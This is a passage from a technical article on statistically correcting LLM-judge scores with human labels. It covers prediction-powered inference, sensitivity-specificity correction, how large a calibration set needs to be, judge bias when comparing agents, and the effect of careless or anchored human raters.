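*N* is the total number of conversations, including the *m* with human labels. In the worked case, ρ² is 0.29, so the 200 human labels and the judge scores together are as informative as about 262 human labels alone. A thousand judge scores therefore add as much information as 62 more human labels would. Even unlimited judge scores would only raise the total to 280, because the judge's scores are weakly related to human ratings.

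Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which gives a gain of roughly 1.5 times in his simulations. He considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. Many judges of dialogue quality will fall short of 0.4 because ρ² can't exceed the reliability of the human labels. If single ratings are as noisy as those Müller and colleagues collected, even a perfect judge could replace only 12% to 30% of them. Averaging five ratings per conversation would raise ρ², but each label would then require five ratings.

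Tests on real data have produced small savings or none. Chen and colleagues took human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used a random 10% as calibration data. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The sensitivity-specificity correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which are nearly uninformative. The tuned method gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. The 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would have given narrower intervals on their own, about 23 to 26 points by the ordinary formula, so the judges seem to have saved no human labels.

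*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models check one another's answers to exam questions, and corrected the results for each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers by hand, and the best pairing reduced the number by about a third. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge could look accurate by approving nearly everything. Tuned prediction-powered inference should do better than the correction used in the paper, but the comparison ignored the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration.

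*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) is the largest test, though it covers work tasks instead of conversations. It used 45,796 ratings by US workers, who scored AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they had experience. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant a response was usable without edits. The study compared 33 versions of LLM judges with the workers on 4,501 of these ratings.

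All 33 judges ranked responses better than chance, but their acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. A judge's average score could be close to the workers' average even when its acceptance rate was not. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers on average, but it accepted 78.4% of them because its scores clustered near the cut-off.

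Lyu and Thompson then calibrated the judges with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve to the human scores. This reduced the average bias to 0.003 points or less for every judge that had scored nearly all the responses. Acceptance rates computed by counting the calibrated scores that reached 7 were still typically off by 10.7 percentage points, because calibrated predictions bunch around the average. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly cut the overall error to 0.1 points or less. But predicting a constant without using the judge's scores did equally well, so removing the bias didn't show that the judge contributed anything.

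The judges also saved few human labels. Calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual worker ratings, so an experimenter with similar ratings would save at most about one label in twelve. Prediction-powered estimates using raw judge scores and a tuned weight varied between 0.96 and 1.02 times as much as estimates from human labels alone. Because only one worker rated each response, some of the unexplained variation is rater noise, and the 8.5% figure may understate how well the judges track quality.

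### Choosing the size of a calibration set

The right size for the calibration sample depends on how precise the estimate must be. The table continues the worked example, with a human pass rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. It assumes that judge scores are free and unlimited and that the calibration sample is random.

| 95% interval wanted | Human labels alone | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Sensitivity-specificity correction |
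|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 labels | 66 labels | 231 labels |
| ±5 points | 369 labels | 264 labels | 922 labels |
| ±3 points | 1,025 labels | 732 labels | 2,562 labels |

In an example from Lee and colleagues, their correction gives an interval less than 10 points wide with about 200 labels, compared with 24 points in the worked case, which also has 200 labels. The judge in their example passes 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected pass rate is 0%. A pass rate can't be negative, which cuts off half of the interval.

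To use labels more efficiently, they also suggest running a small pilot, then labeling more of whichever kind of conversation, passes or failures, contributes more to the uncertainty. This helps when the two contributions are very unequal. In the worked case, the ideal split of about 96 passes and 104 failures would narrow the interval only from ±12.1 to ±11.9.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and he advises aiming for at least 30 per experimental condition. With very few labels, prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the labels alone, partly because the best weight is hard to estimate. The package therefore adjusts the weight to account for this uncertainty.

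The minimum of 15 labels is meant to keep the method from breaking down, but it doesn't guarantee a useful answer. With 15 labels and the judge from the worked case, the interval is still about ±21 points. With 30 labels and 300 conversations per condition, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 labels. An experimenter who can afford to have people score all 300 conversations may prefer that.

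The 32 conversations that Züfle and colleagues recommend give a rough common scale. In the example with a human SD of 1.2, the average of 32 human scores has an interval of about ±0.4 points, which is too wide to show that an agent deserves 7.7 rather than 7.5. The researchers also chose the conversations by search rather than at random, so the set isn't suitable for estimating another experiment's average by prediction-powered inference.

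### High agreement is not a reason to skip the correction

Many researchers check that an LLM judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo shows how this can go wrong, using 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

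One researcher averaged the scores of six LLM judges and compared them with human scores for 30 random essays per topic. The weighted kappa was 0.66, which many researchers would report as substantial agreement. But an ordinary test on the judges' scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the judges had scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low on a 5-point scale. A test that corrected for these errors found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When he redrew the 30 essays 300 times, the corrected test gave a false positive in 5.0% of draws, the rate expected by chance.

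An overall agreement figure mostly reflects how well judges tell good essays from bad ones, so it can be high even if they slightly favour one topic. Agreement could likewise be high in a dialogue experiment even if a judge slightly favours one agent's style. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of false alarms was greatest at a weighted kappa of around 0.80 to 0.90. A judge with little random error gives narrow confidence intervals, which make a small bias look like a real difference.

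The corrected test requires human labels on a random sample of dialogues. If people score only the dialogues that are easiest to label, or those that are hard for the judge, the judge's errors on that sample won't represent its errors elsewhere. Researchers also need a separate set of dialogues for improving the judge's prompt. If they adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with people on the calibration set, the judge will look more accurate on that set than it is on the remaining dialogues.

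### One calibration set for several agents

Using human labels from one agent's dialogues to correct another agent's scores is risky because the result can depend heavily on the correction method. Suppose the 200 calibration dialogues came from agent A, and the same judge passes 50% of agent B's dialogues. The sensitivity-specificity correction gives an estimated human pass rate of 20% for B, while untuned prediction-powered inference gives 40% and the tuned version gives about 50%.

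If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents, 20% is correct. Lee and colleagues make this argument for their method and confirm it in simulations. Prediction-powered inference gives the wrong answer here because it assumes the average gap between judge and people is the same for both agents, but that gap depends on how many dialogues deserve to fail. The tuned version, which is the most precise of the three in the original case, is the furthest off in this one.

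But judges may not make the same errors for every agent. Suppose agent B writes more confidently, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.6 to 0.4. People would pass 60% of A's dialogues and 55% of B's, but the judge passes 70% of A's and 76.5% of B's, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives (0.765 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 73%, which widens B's apparent lead from 6.5 points to 13.

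Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data when comparing how often two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions correctly. He measured the judges' quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 in the worked case. J is also the denominator of the sensitivity-specificity correction, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

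In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same kind of reversal.

When each model had its own human labels, tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points with both judges. Because the judges were so weak, the estimates depended mostly on the human-labelled sample, which may have been unrepresentative by chance.

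Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If J clearly differs, the two systems need separate error rates. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that they can share one set. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were nearly tied, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

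The safest way to compare agents is to have people label a random sample of each agent's dialogues. Prediction-powered inference then works even if the judge treats the agents differently, because each agent has its own correction. This requires more human labels, but an experimenter would need most of them anyway to check whether the judge's errors are stable. Switching to a new judge takes less work, since it only requires running the new judge on the dialogues that people have already labelled.

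### Correcting towards unreliable people

All these methods treat human scores as correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) disputes this, citing biased and inconsistent raters, and argues that judges trained on human ratings inherit these faults. A statistical correction can add the same faults to a judge's scores even if the judge was never trained on human ratings.

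Return to the judge that passes 70% of dialogues, and suppose careful raters would pass 60%. The experimenter instead hires raters who are in a hurry and miss the faults in half of the bad dialogues. They pass the good 60% and another 20%, for a total of 80%. Prediction-powered inference gives

0.70 − (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.80

If the judge and the hurried raters miss faults independently, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.775 and a specificity of 0.6 when measured against these raters. The other correction therefore gives (0.70 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.375, which is also 0.80. The correction has increased the judge's overestimate from 10 points to 20.

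The hurried raters' errors also distort comparisons between agents. If careful raters would pass 60% of one agent's dialogues and 50% of another's, the hurried raters would pass 80% and 75%. Correcting judge scores to match the hurried ratings halves the difference between the agents, even if each agent has its own calibration set.

Anchoring can hide part of the judge's bias. Suppose a judge's scores average 8.2 and raters would average 6.5 on their own, but they see the judge's scores first and move halfway towards them. Their average becomes 7.35, so the judge appears to be 0.85 points too high instead of 1.7, and the correction removes only half of its bias. The raters' scores also correlate more strongly with the judge's, which raises ρ² and overstates how many human labels the judge saves.

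If second-language raters shifted scores by a constant amount, such as the extra 0.4 points for warmth in the earlier example, judge scores calibrated to their ratings would include the full shift.

Since the correction can't detect any of this, it makes sense to spend more on each human label and collect fewer of them. In the worked case, 100 careful ratings alone would give an interval of about ±10 points around 60%, while 200 hurried ratings would give about ±5.5 points around 80%.
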